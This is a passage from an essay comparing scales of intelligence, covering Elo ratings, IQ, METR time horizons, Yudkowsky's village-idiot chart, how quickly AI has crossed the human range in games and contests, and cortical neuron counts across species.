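Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition of intelligence, as success at goals across many environments, into a formula for universal intelligence:

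Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

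The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a card game, whose shortest programs took 2 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game would score about 0.23, and an agent with the opposite results about 0.05. On another reference machine the maze might take 5 bits and the card game 2, which would swap the two scores, so even the order of two agents can depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. The lengths on any two machines differ by no more than some constant, since either machine can run a program that simulates the other, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

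The formula also caps scores at 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1. If a dog scored 0.1 and a human 0.4, no machine could outscore the human by the same ratio, since that would take a score of 1.6. Nobody knows the real scores, because no program can calculate K for every environment and nobody has tested a dog in more than a few of them.

Elo ratings come from chess and have a much more practical meaning. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

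P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should win about ten times for each loss, counting a draw as half a win, and a player 800 points ahead should win about a hundred times. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the vertical axis in charts of AI progress, explains that these ratings can be converted into odds to give a true ratio scale. On that scale, a player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent.

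On this scale, a proportional analogy between minds can be exactly true. Suppose a chess master is 400 points above a club player, and a program is 400 points above the master. Then the program is to the master as the master is to the club player, and the formula predicts that the program will beat the club player at odds of about a hundred to one. A series of games between the two can test this prediction.

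A dog cannot be placed on the chess rating scale, because it would lose every game and any finite rating implies some chance of winning. Similarly, the best chess programs now never lose to humans, so the gap between programs and humans has to be measured through a chain of intermediate players. Games between the best programs mostly end in draws from the normal starting position, so tournaments start them from lopsided positions to find out which is better. The scale also measures only how often one player beats another, so a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not obviously a thousand times better at writing software.

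The choice of unit also affects a well-known argument that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. Thorstad bases it on a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and modeling oil reservoirs. But Elo ratings are logarithms of odds, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year. The same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Both units are legitimate, so the chess and Go results support Thorstad's conclusion only if ratings are the better measure of ability. The results from the other three fields need a separate answer.

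Neuron counts have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful, but they measure what a brain consists of, not what it can do. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and a computer has none. Counting a computer's transistors instead leads to odd results. Thorstad calculates that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

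IQ scores are based on rankings. Testers rank people by their total scores, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because testers defined the scale that way. An IQ of 190 corresponds to about one person in a billion, so among the roughly eight billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ a little above 190. A machine IQ of 1,000 would be a rank in a population that doesn't exist. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the tests at best correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans. The same correlation may not hold in a machine.

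### METR's time horizon

Arguments about AI progress now most often use the time horizon, a measure from the testing organization METR, whose charts inform many forecasts. As Witkin describes in *Against the METR graph*, METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The chance of success is σ(α(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon, α sets how steeply success falls off, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero, where *t* equals *h*.

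*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

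Hours form a ratio scale, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but it is much less clear that a model with the longer horizon is twice as capable. The post on vertical axes gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have been a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which almost nobody believes. On a logarithmic scale, the update was one advance among many, at about 1.3 doublings.

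The post also suggests that the growth is exponential because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how hard the task is for them. An adult recalls an entry in the multiplication table at once, while a child has to work it out, and the same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If human times generally behave like this, an AI whose ability grew steadily would have an exponentially growing horizon. The post adds that the data fit another description equally well, in which one treats time as the true measure of ability and ability itself grows exponentially.

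Part of METR's result holds under either description. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number changes the unit but not the ratios between horizons, as on any ratio scale.

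Time horizons cannot measure the whole range from dogs to superintelligence. A dog has no horizon because it finishes no software tasks. Humans do have horizons, and the forum post puts that of METR's own human testers at about an hour and a half, since they also fail at some long tasks. For a superintelligence, the scale fails on tasks that no human could ever finish, because those tasks have no human completion time. The post's example is how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If a superintelligence's advantage lay in doing what people cannot do at any speed, the scale would not measure its most distinctive work.

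The tasks also test a narrower range of abilities than the word "capability" suggests. Among other differences from real work, METR has noted that a computer can score all of the tasks, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes.

### Many dimensions

All these measures rank minds on a single scale, and some writers think no such scale exists. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, he challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. There is no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though squirrels are dim in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence with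 the old ladder of evolution, which had humans on the top rung although every living species has been evolving for equally long.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar view by imagining what a single score would require. Someone would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on each, and combine the results. A system might score 3.56 on one such model and very differently on another that was just as reasonable. For example, one mind might score 9 for planning and 3 for memory, and another 4 and 6. With equal weights, the first is ahead by an average of 6 to 5. If memory counts three times as much as planning, the second is ahead by 5.5 to 4.5.

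They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one, combining superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture they had recognized correctly after a change too slight for a person to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, which counts against critics who take such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

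Dogs and humans are both mammals and have many needs in common. A superintelligence may differ from humans in kind at least as much as in degree, which weakens the comparison between the two gaps. Any single number for the gap between humans and a superintelligence would omit most of what separates them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry, that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be so human-centered that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so a machine that far exceeded humans on it would matter enormously. This is a good answer if the concern is what a machine might do to human life. But it doesn't make the gap between humans and machines comparable with the gap between dogs and humans, because a human-centered measure will distort the dog's intelligence most.

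### Dominance

Kelly's conclusion is still too strong, because some comparisons do not depend on how the dimensions are weighted. A third mind that scored 10 for planning and 7 for memory would beat both minds in the example whatever the weights. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Establishing dominance requires only a ranking within each task, not a unit, a zero point or a rule for trading planning against memory. Dominance also avoids the problem of choosing a reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, because an agent that earns at least as much reward in every environment, and more in some, scores higher on every machine.

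In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is slightly weaker because it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains of interest, rather than in every intellectual activity.

Dominance makes sense only relative to a chosen set of tasks, because no agent, however intelligent, dominates a dog in every possible environment. If a box releases food only to an animal that barks at it for an hour and never tries anything else, a dog might well do better than an engineer. For any two agents that behave differently, someone can design an environment that rewards the less capable one for exactly what it does. Choosing the tasks is much less demanding than weighting them, since people can agree that medicine, engineering and persuasion belong on the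 list without agreeing on how much each is worth.

Humans are better than dogs at nearly everything on a sensible list of abilities, with a few exceptions such as following a scent, at which dogs are far better. People get around these exceptions by using instruments or dogs. If a superintelligence stood in the same relation to humans, it would be better at nearly everything that matters and would have some way of coping with the rest.

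Kelly doubts that such a machine will exist. He points out that machines as a class can outdo a person at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He attributes this to a rule of engineering that nothing can be the best at every function at once. The rule applies better to bodies than to software. A car that also had to climb trees would be a worse car, but a computer can store a chess program and a weather model side by side and run whichever one the task needs, though this takes more memory and money. People already do something similar when they use a calculator. It is still hard to know which program to use on a task that doesn't fit any of them.

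Today's AI models do not dominate people, since even one weak area that matters is enough to rule out dominance. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgment from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Training by trial and error has improved AI most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a direction for research. It is uncertain whether the weak areas will catch up.

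### Is there a general factor?

If abilities were unrelated, one mind would be very unlikely to dominate another, because it would have to be better at each ability separately. Dominance is much more likely if one underlying factor raises all abilities together.

Among humans, there is good evidence for a general factor of intelligence, which psychologists call *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests as different as reaction time and general knowledge. IQ, which estimates *g*, is a fairly good predictor of success at school and work, and even of avoiding fatal accidents. The psychologist Howard Gardner has long argued that people instead have a set of more specific abilities. Some of the agreement between tests may also arise because test designers avoid questions that depend on specialized knowledge or familiarity with the language.

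Similarly, AI models that do better on one benchmark mostly do better on others, and the research group Epoch AI combines the results into a single number, its Capabilities Index. The index has the same weakness as IQ, because the intervals between scores come from the statistical model behind it. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale.

A general factor within one group does not imply a general factor across groups. The post on vertical axes suggests that test results share a factor among people because human brains resemble each other, and among language models because the models resemble each other. If people took the AI benchmarks and models took the IQ tests, the results would still agree to some extent, but much less than within either group, because models and people find different things hard.

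The evidence from comparisons between animal species is also mixed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel read the research as showing that different mental skills correlate poorly across species, because each species evolved to be good at the skills its way of life demands. The squirrel's memory for acorns fits this reading. There is some contrary evidence among primates, where species that often use tools also tend to innovate and learn from each other. A general factor of intelligence across primates would support placing chimpanzees and humans on one scale, but it would not support adding a machine, which has neither a primate brain nor a primate's evolutionary history.

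The best evidence for a factor that reaches that far would be a system that improved at everything when its developers improved one ability. The correlation among AI benchmarks is evidence of this kind, but it is weaker than it looks because developers often work on many abilities at once, and people tend to create benchmarks for tasks that current models are beginning to manage.

### Comparisons that need no single scale

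Saying that one mind is as far beyond a second as the second is beyond a third requires a scale of overall intelligence, which nobody has. Such comparisons can still be sound on a single measure, such as speed. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he says it would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being works about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. There is no matching ratio between humans and dogs, because a dog would not build an atomic bomb even if it had 158 million times as long. The being would still be astonishing, but the figure for its speed conveys that better than the comparison with dogs does.

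People can also describe a gap by listing the abilities that one mind has and the other lacks. A dog cannot read a contract, plan for next winter or prove a theorem. If a machine could do things of comparable importance that no human could, a similar list would describe the gap between humans and the machine, and nobody would have to decide which list was longer. This approach, which is close to what Chalmers's H was for, considers particular abilities and their consequences instead of the distance between two minds.

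Most of the five conclusions still hold after this change. There is room above human ability if some possible mind does better than people at the tasks that matter, and this comparison requires only a ranking. The conclusions about understanding, control and treatment do not need a single scale either, because they depend on particular abilities and motives.

If gaps in intelligence can't be compared, the conclusion that AI will cross the human range quickly is weakened the most, because it relies on one distance being much shorter than another. Yudkowsky's chart places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, but its axis has no unit. A chart that placed them far apart would fit the same facts about what the two men can do. On that chart, scientific achievement would rise in step with intelligence, while on Yudkowsky's it would rise sharply over a small interval. Researchers can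 still measure how long machines take to cross the human range on a particular task, by counting the years from when a machine first matched a beginner to when one first beat the best human.

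## How wide the range of human ability is

The chart that places the village idiot beside Einstein comes from lectures by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who explained it in an essay, *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The line continues far to the right, where he would put imaginary minds such as a computer the size of a planet. He wrote that the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top because people deal socially only with other people.

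Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had read about planet-sized brains at twelve. He admitted that fiction is not evidence, but thought reading it helps people imagine a world where humans are not the most intelligent beings.

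People have read the chart both as a picture of the space of possible minds and as a forecast of how long AI will take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. The essay is mostly about the space of minds and gives no dates. But in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected that AI would at some point pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades.

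### From similar brains to a fast crossing

The argument for a fast crossing has four steps.

1. Human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are what Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks".
2. The human range is therefore small beside the gap between a human and a chimpanzee.
3. The effort of developing a mind follows this distance, so turning a village idiot into an Einstein should take little work compared with building the village idiot.
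4. AI will therefore cross the human range quickly.

Scott Alexander illustrated the argument with hypothetical dates in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knew it could match an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day.

The list of shared brain parts is weak evidence, because chimpanzees have all three parts too. Anna Salamon gave a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. The genetic differences between chimpanzees and humans took far longer to evolve than the differences among humans, so the human range is narrow on a scale of design effort. But she pointed out that the range might look very different on a scale of what each mind can accomplish. For example, a village idiot and a chimpanzee have contributed about equally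 to physics, while Einstein contributed much more.

Yudkowsky accepted that these are different scales but doubted that they diverge very far. He wanted the chart to measure whatever in a mind produces achievements, and achievements also depend on circumstances. He imagined a virus that killed so many highly intelligent people that the distribution of intelligence fell by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, he argued, and some would be people who in our world would have managed a McDonald's, because adults would have thought them bright from an early age and educated them accordingly. He may well be right about restaurant managers, but his argument doesn't show that any education would turn the village idiot into Einstein.

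### How much people differ

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and likely course of AI, collected evidence in *The range of human intelligence* that people differ enormously in what they can do. It reports that the physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Both examples include only people able enough to be in the field at all. Some people cannot do a given task any better than they would in a coma, and AI Impacts suspects that others are spread over the whole range from there to world champion.

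Large differences in output can come from much smaller differences in ability. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, and found that they usually differed by a factor of only two or three. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of three such abilities, perhaps choosing problems, solving them and writing up the results. If the best scientist is 2.2 times as good as the worst at each, the best will produce more than ten times as much (2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2 ≈ 10.6). The tenfold range of output in Shockley's laboratories could therefore come from abilities that vary much less. But a machine with the worst researcher's output would still have to increase it tenfold to match the best, and that matters more for forecasting what AI will be able to do than the range of the underlying abilities.

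Alexander considered the possibility that the human range is vast by imagining a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein after fifty. It would spend three-quarters of those fifty years within the human range, even though the village idiot is far more intelligent than a chimpanzee.

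The numbers are invented, and the real measurements that Alexander tried don't settle the matter. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human if measured as a ratio, but smaller if measured as a difference. Chalmers's AI++ has the same problem with scales. Brain volumes in a sample of 46 men ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains in the sample therefore differed by 450 cubic centimeters, almost as much as the 550 between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. But brain volume is a poor guide to intelligence within a species, and Alexander used it only for a very rough estimate.

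A vast human range would only partly ease worries about a sudden jump. Evolution produced humans from apelike ancestors quickly by its own standards. If that change was as large as Alexander's numbers imply, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make much bigger by adding more hydrogen. Similarly, AI could take a long time to reach Einstein's level and then soon go far beyond it.

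### Broken rocket cars

The most damaging objection to the four-step argument is that similarity between designs does not show that it is easy to improve one into another. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. An amateur building a car from scratch notices the similarity and concludes that once the homemade car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as a rocket.

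An amateur's homemade car might go two miles an hour, as fast as a broken rocket car, and still be much further from going fast. The rocket car may only have a hole in its fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, because almost all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. The homemade car has had none of that work, and getting it to several hundred miles an hour could take the equivalent of two centuries of engineering. Similarly, the most intelligent people may have the same brain design as everyone else, with fewer faults. A machine that performs like a badly impaired person may therefore need much more than a few repairs to perform like a genius.

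Grace adds an extreme case. The brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of dead humans long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to rapidly surpass living humans.

Harmful mutations could plausibly explain why people vary in this way. Every generation acquires new ones, and natural selection gradually removes them. The number people carry at any time depends on the balance between these two processes. If many of the mutations impair thinking, people will differ considerably in intelligence, whether designing a better brain is easy or nearly impossible. The spread of human ability is therefore weak evidence about how hard it will be for an engineer to make the next improvement.

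This objection shows two flaws in the argument. Small defects can cause large differences in performance, so people who share a design may still vary widely in ability. And even when two brains differ little in design, because one is a damaged copy of the other, a machine with a different starting point may need a great deal of effort to cross the gap between them. But the objection also weakens the opposite argument, that AI must cross the human range slowly because people differ so much. Cases in which machines have crossed the range are better evidence of how fast they do it.

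### How long machines have taken

Chess has the best records. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human. It dates the start to 1957, when the first complete chess program played at roughly a beginner's level, though the sources for early ratings are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, but one match doesn't establish who is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore dates the end to 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human 2851.

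Programs gained an average of about 43 rating points a year over that period. From 2006 to 2020 the best rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year, so progress continued at nearly the same pace above the human range as within it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the human level isn't special, but it doesn't fit the idea that programs advance rapidly from beginner to champion. Programs also spent almost no time below the human range, because the first one that could play a full game was already as good as a beginner.

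Go programs took more than thirty years to get from human beginner level to beating the world's top player. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and by October a new version was winning 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 another program beat the second-highest-rated player in history.

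Alexander had once used Go as evidence for a fast crossing. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, four games to one. Both descriptions of Go are accurate, because in those six months programs advanced only from the level of professionals to that of the champion, and most of the human range lies below professionals.

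Chess programs took decades to improve from the level of a poor human player to that of the best. Alexander suggests that this may be because people use very little of their brains' power when they play chess. He imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it does only a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. If evolution built human brains for other work, a bad chess player may be using their brain in a similarly inefficient way, while a master has found a way to use much more of its power. This would explain the wide human range in chess, but it might not apply to seeing or moving. Alexander doubted that this was the full explanation, since in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

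He also considered that a program's level may be an average of very unequal skills. Long after Deep Blue's victory, people could still find positions that computers handled badly, and a human working with a computer could beat either alone. So a machine can seem to stay at a human level for years while being much better than people at some parts of the task and much worse at others.

More recent crossings of the human range have been much faster. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, students under twenty try to solve six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that an AI system scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while students have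 two sessions of four and a half hours. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a version of Google's Gemini model scored 35 that year, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. OpenAI's model got the same score, while five students got full marks.

In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42, a perfect score, at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported this as the first perfect result by an AI. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reported that Huawei's system and seven of the 666 students also got full marks. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to four other AI models, which all scored 42.

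Programming contests show a similar pace. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI's system was in the 49th percentile in 2024, just below a bronze medal. In 2025 it was in the 98th, behind only five of 330 contestants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 contest, where the best student scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The system had the same limits as the students on time, internet access and submissions.

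University students and professionals lost their lead over AI at about the same time. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, and a Gemini model also reached gold-medal level (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan invite twelve of the world's best competitive programmers to each division. In 2025 a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the division for open-ended problems, and the company's models were not yet good enough to enter the division for exact solutions. A year later OpenAI won both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the exact division it scored 8,300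 points to the best human's 4,300 and solved two problems that no finalist could.

| Task | Where the count starts | Where it ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1952, respectable amateur | 1994, beats the second-highest-rated player ever | 42 |
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | 49 |
| Go | by 1987, better than a beginner | 2017, better than the best human | over 30 |
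| Mathematical Olympiad | 2024, top of the silver medals | 2026, perfect score | 2 |
| Informatics Olympiad | 2024, middle of the contestants | 2026, above the best contestant | 2 |

The two-year figures should be read with the same caution as AlphaGo's six months. Even the weakest students at an Olympiad are among the best in their countries, so these contests measure only the upper part of the human range. As a rough comparison, professional level in chess is about 2200, and at 43 points a year a program would need about sixteen years to get from there to Carlsen's peak. Crossing the upper part of the range in two years is faster, although chess ratings and Olympiad points have no common unit.

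The contests also don't measure how long AI took to get from the level of an average adult to that of an average contestant. It isn't clear when that period would begin in mathematics, because calculators were better than nearly everyone at arithmetic decades before any program could write an Olympiad proof. And a contest with a maximum score can hide progress. A machine that scores a perfect 42 ties with seven students, but the score can't show how far above them the machine might be, and AI has since solved open problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

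One result from the Nemotron project resembles Yudkowsky's "engine tweaks". A small model initially scored 130 on the 2025 informatics problems. Further training raised its score to 291, and having it repeatedly write, test and revise different solutions raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The basic design of the network stayed the same. This suggests that once a design is good enough, developers can sometimes cover a large part of the human range with adjustments. The result is consistent with Grace's argument, since the small model already incorporated years of other people's design work, like a rocket car that needed tuning.

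AI Impacts warns against assuming that machines will take as long to cross the human range as they did in the past if they start to improve in a different way, for instance by redesigning themselves. The contest results strengthen this warning, since anyone who expected programming to take forty years, as checkers and chess did, would have been badly wrong.

### The 2025 exchange over the chart

In 2025 a Twitter user called the chart's tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein "completely wrong" and said this was the biggest lesson of the past few years. Yudkowsky replied that he had indeed underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that AI had crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years. He said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released by OpenAI in 2024. He had also won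 a bet on the subject against people who expected slower progress.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, shared the reply on a forum where many of the chart's old defenders write. He said he had long considered the chart the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been about the course of AI, and asked how the admission changed Yudkowsky's other views. Another participant was puzzled, because they took the essay's point to be that the differences people know from everyday life are a poor guide to how large differences between minds can be, and thought recent AI had no bearing on that. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy.

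Yudkowsky then told him that there was nothing to take back. He had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and had not thought either of them was discussing the size of the space above Einstein.

Some participants defended the forecast by arguing that progress had been gradual because of the kind of AI developers built. Language models learn by imitating human text. The internet has plenty of ordinary writing, which quickly brings a model to roughly ordinary human level, but very little writing by geniuses, so further progress takes more work. On this view, a different kind of AI might still cross the human range in one leap. Another participant replied that measures such as METR's time horizon had risen smoothly, with no sign of slowing once models could imitate ordinary people. Others said that language models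 had not yet tested the forecast, because they were already superhuman at some tasks and worse than almost anyone at others, and so had never been at the village idiot's level in the relevant sense.

Anyone who takes this last position can't use the chart to forecast the AI that exists. If uneven systems don't count, their results can neither refute the chart nor support it, and people need forecasts for the systems that developers are building.

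As a claim about calendar time, the chart was wrong if "quickly" meant days or weeks, because AI took far longer than that to cross the human range in every field in the table. A few years is a much better guess for the contests, and even five years is short compared with the decades AI researchers needed to reach the bottom of the range. But even a few years is too short for the board games, since chess programs spent nearly their entire history before 2006 between beginner and champion. A five-year crossing also gives people far more time than a weekend would to notice that AI is approaching human ability and respond before AI surpasses it.

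The chart rests on Yudkowsky's argument that evolution had no tendency to push human brains to the limit of what is possible, not on the speed of AI, so the recent record barely weakens it as a claim about the space of minds. As an illustration, his essay points to how hard people must concentrate to multiply two three-digit numbers. He compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made entirely of Jello. This argument would be just as good if Einstein stood far to the right of the village idiot. It supports the claim that there is room above human ability, but not the chart's claim that this room is far larger than everything below it. In chess, the one field here with a long record on both sides of the human limit, programs had by 2020 gone 676 points above Carlsen's peak, about a third of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen. Nobody knows how much headroom chess has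 left, or whether medicine and engineering have more.

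## What separates humans from dogs and apes

How far ability can rise above the human level depends partly on what made humans more capable than other animals. If the same cause could act again, in a bigger brain or in a machine, the step from dogs to humans is some evidence that a further step is possible. If it could act only once, we can learn little from that step about what lies above human ability.

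Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind, but he called the difference "enormous" in an 1871 passage quoted in *why are we so odd?* (Penn, 2011). He thought it would still be immense if people had improved an ape as much as they had improved the wolf in turning it into the dog. Researchers have since proposed four main explanations for the difference: more neurons, a new way of thinking, language, and culture. Many researchers combine two or more of these.

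### More neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues think the best predictor of an animal's mental ability is the number of neurons in its cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. To count the neurons, they dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count the stained nuclei in a sample of the well-mixed liquid under a microscope.

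Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, used this method on eight carnivore species. Their sample included only two dogs, a small mixed-breed with 429 million cortical neurons and a golden retriever with about 625 million. The figures below for elephants and apes come from *The elephant brain in numbers*, and those for whales and humans come from Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The ape figures are estimates.

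| Species | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Cat | 250 million |
| Brown bear | 251 million |
| Dog | 528 million |
| Lion | 545 million |
| Minke whale | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 8 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | 9 billion |
| Human | 16 billion |

Elephants have more neurons in total than people do, but most of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The bear's cortex weighs more than three times as much as the dog's but has half as many neurons. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suggest that food supply limits the bear's count. Neurons use a lot of energy, and a very large carnivore that cannot count on its next meal may be unable to sustain more of them.

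On this account, the human brain is made of the same parts as other primate brains but has unusually many of them. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the proportions expected of any primate with that many neurons. According to a 2024 review, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has the same layers and mix of cell types as the cortex of other great apes.

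Whales used to be the main counterexample to the idea that animals with more cortical neurons are more intelligent. In 2014, *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reported that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many cortical neurons as a human, and pointed out that the whale should be more intelligent if that idea is right. That figure came from sampling slices of brain. An earlier study had used slices to estimate that a minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half of a minke whale's brain and found a quarter of that number. They expect a pilot whale to have about 3 billion too, but they have not counted the neurons in one.

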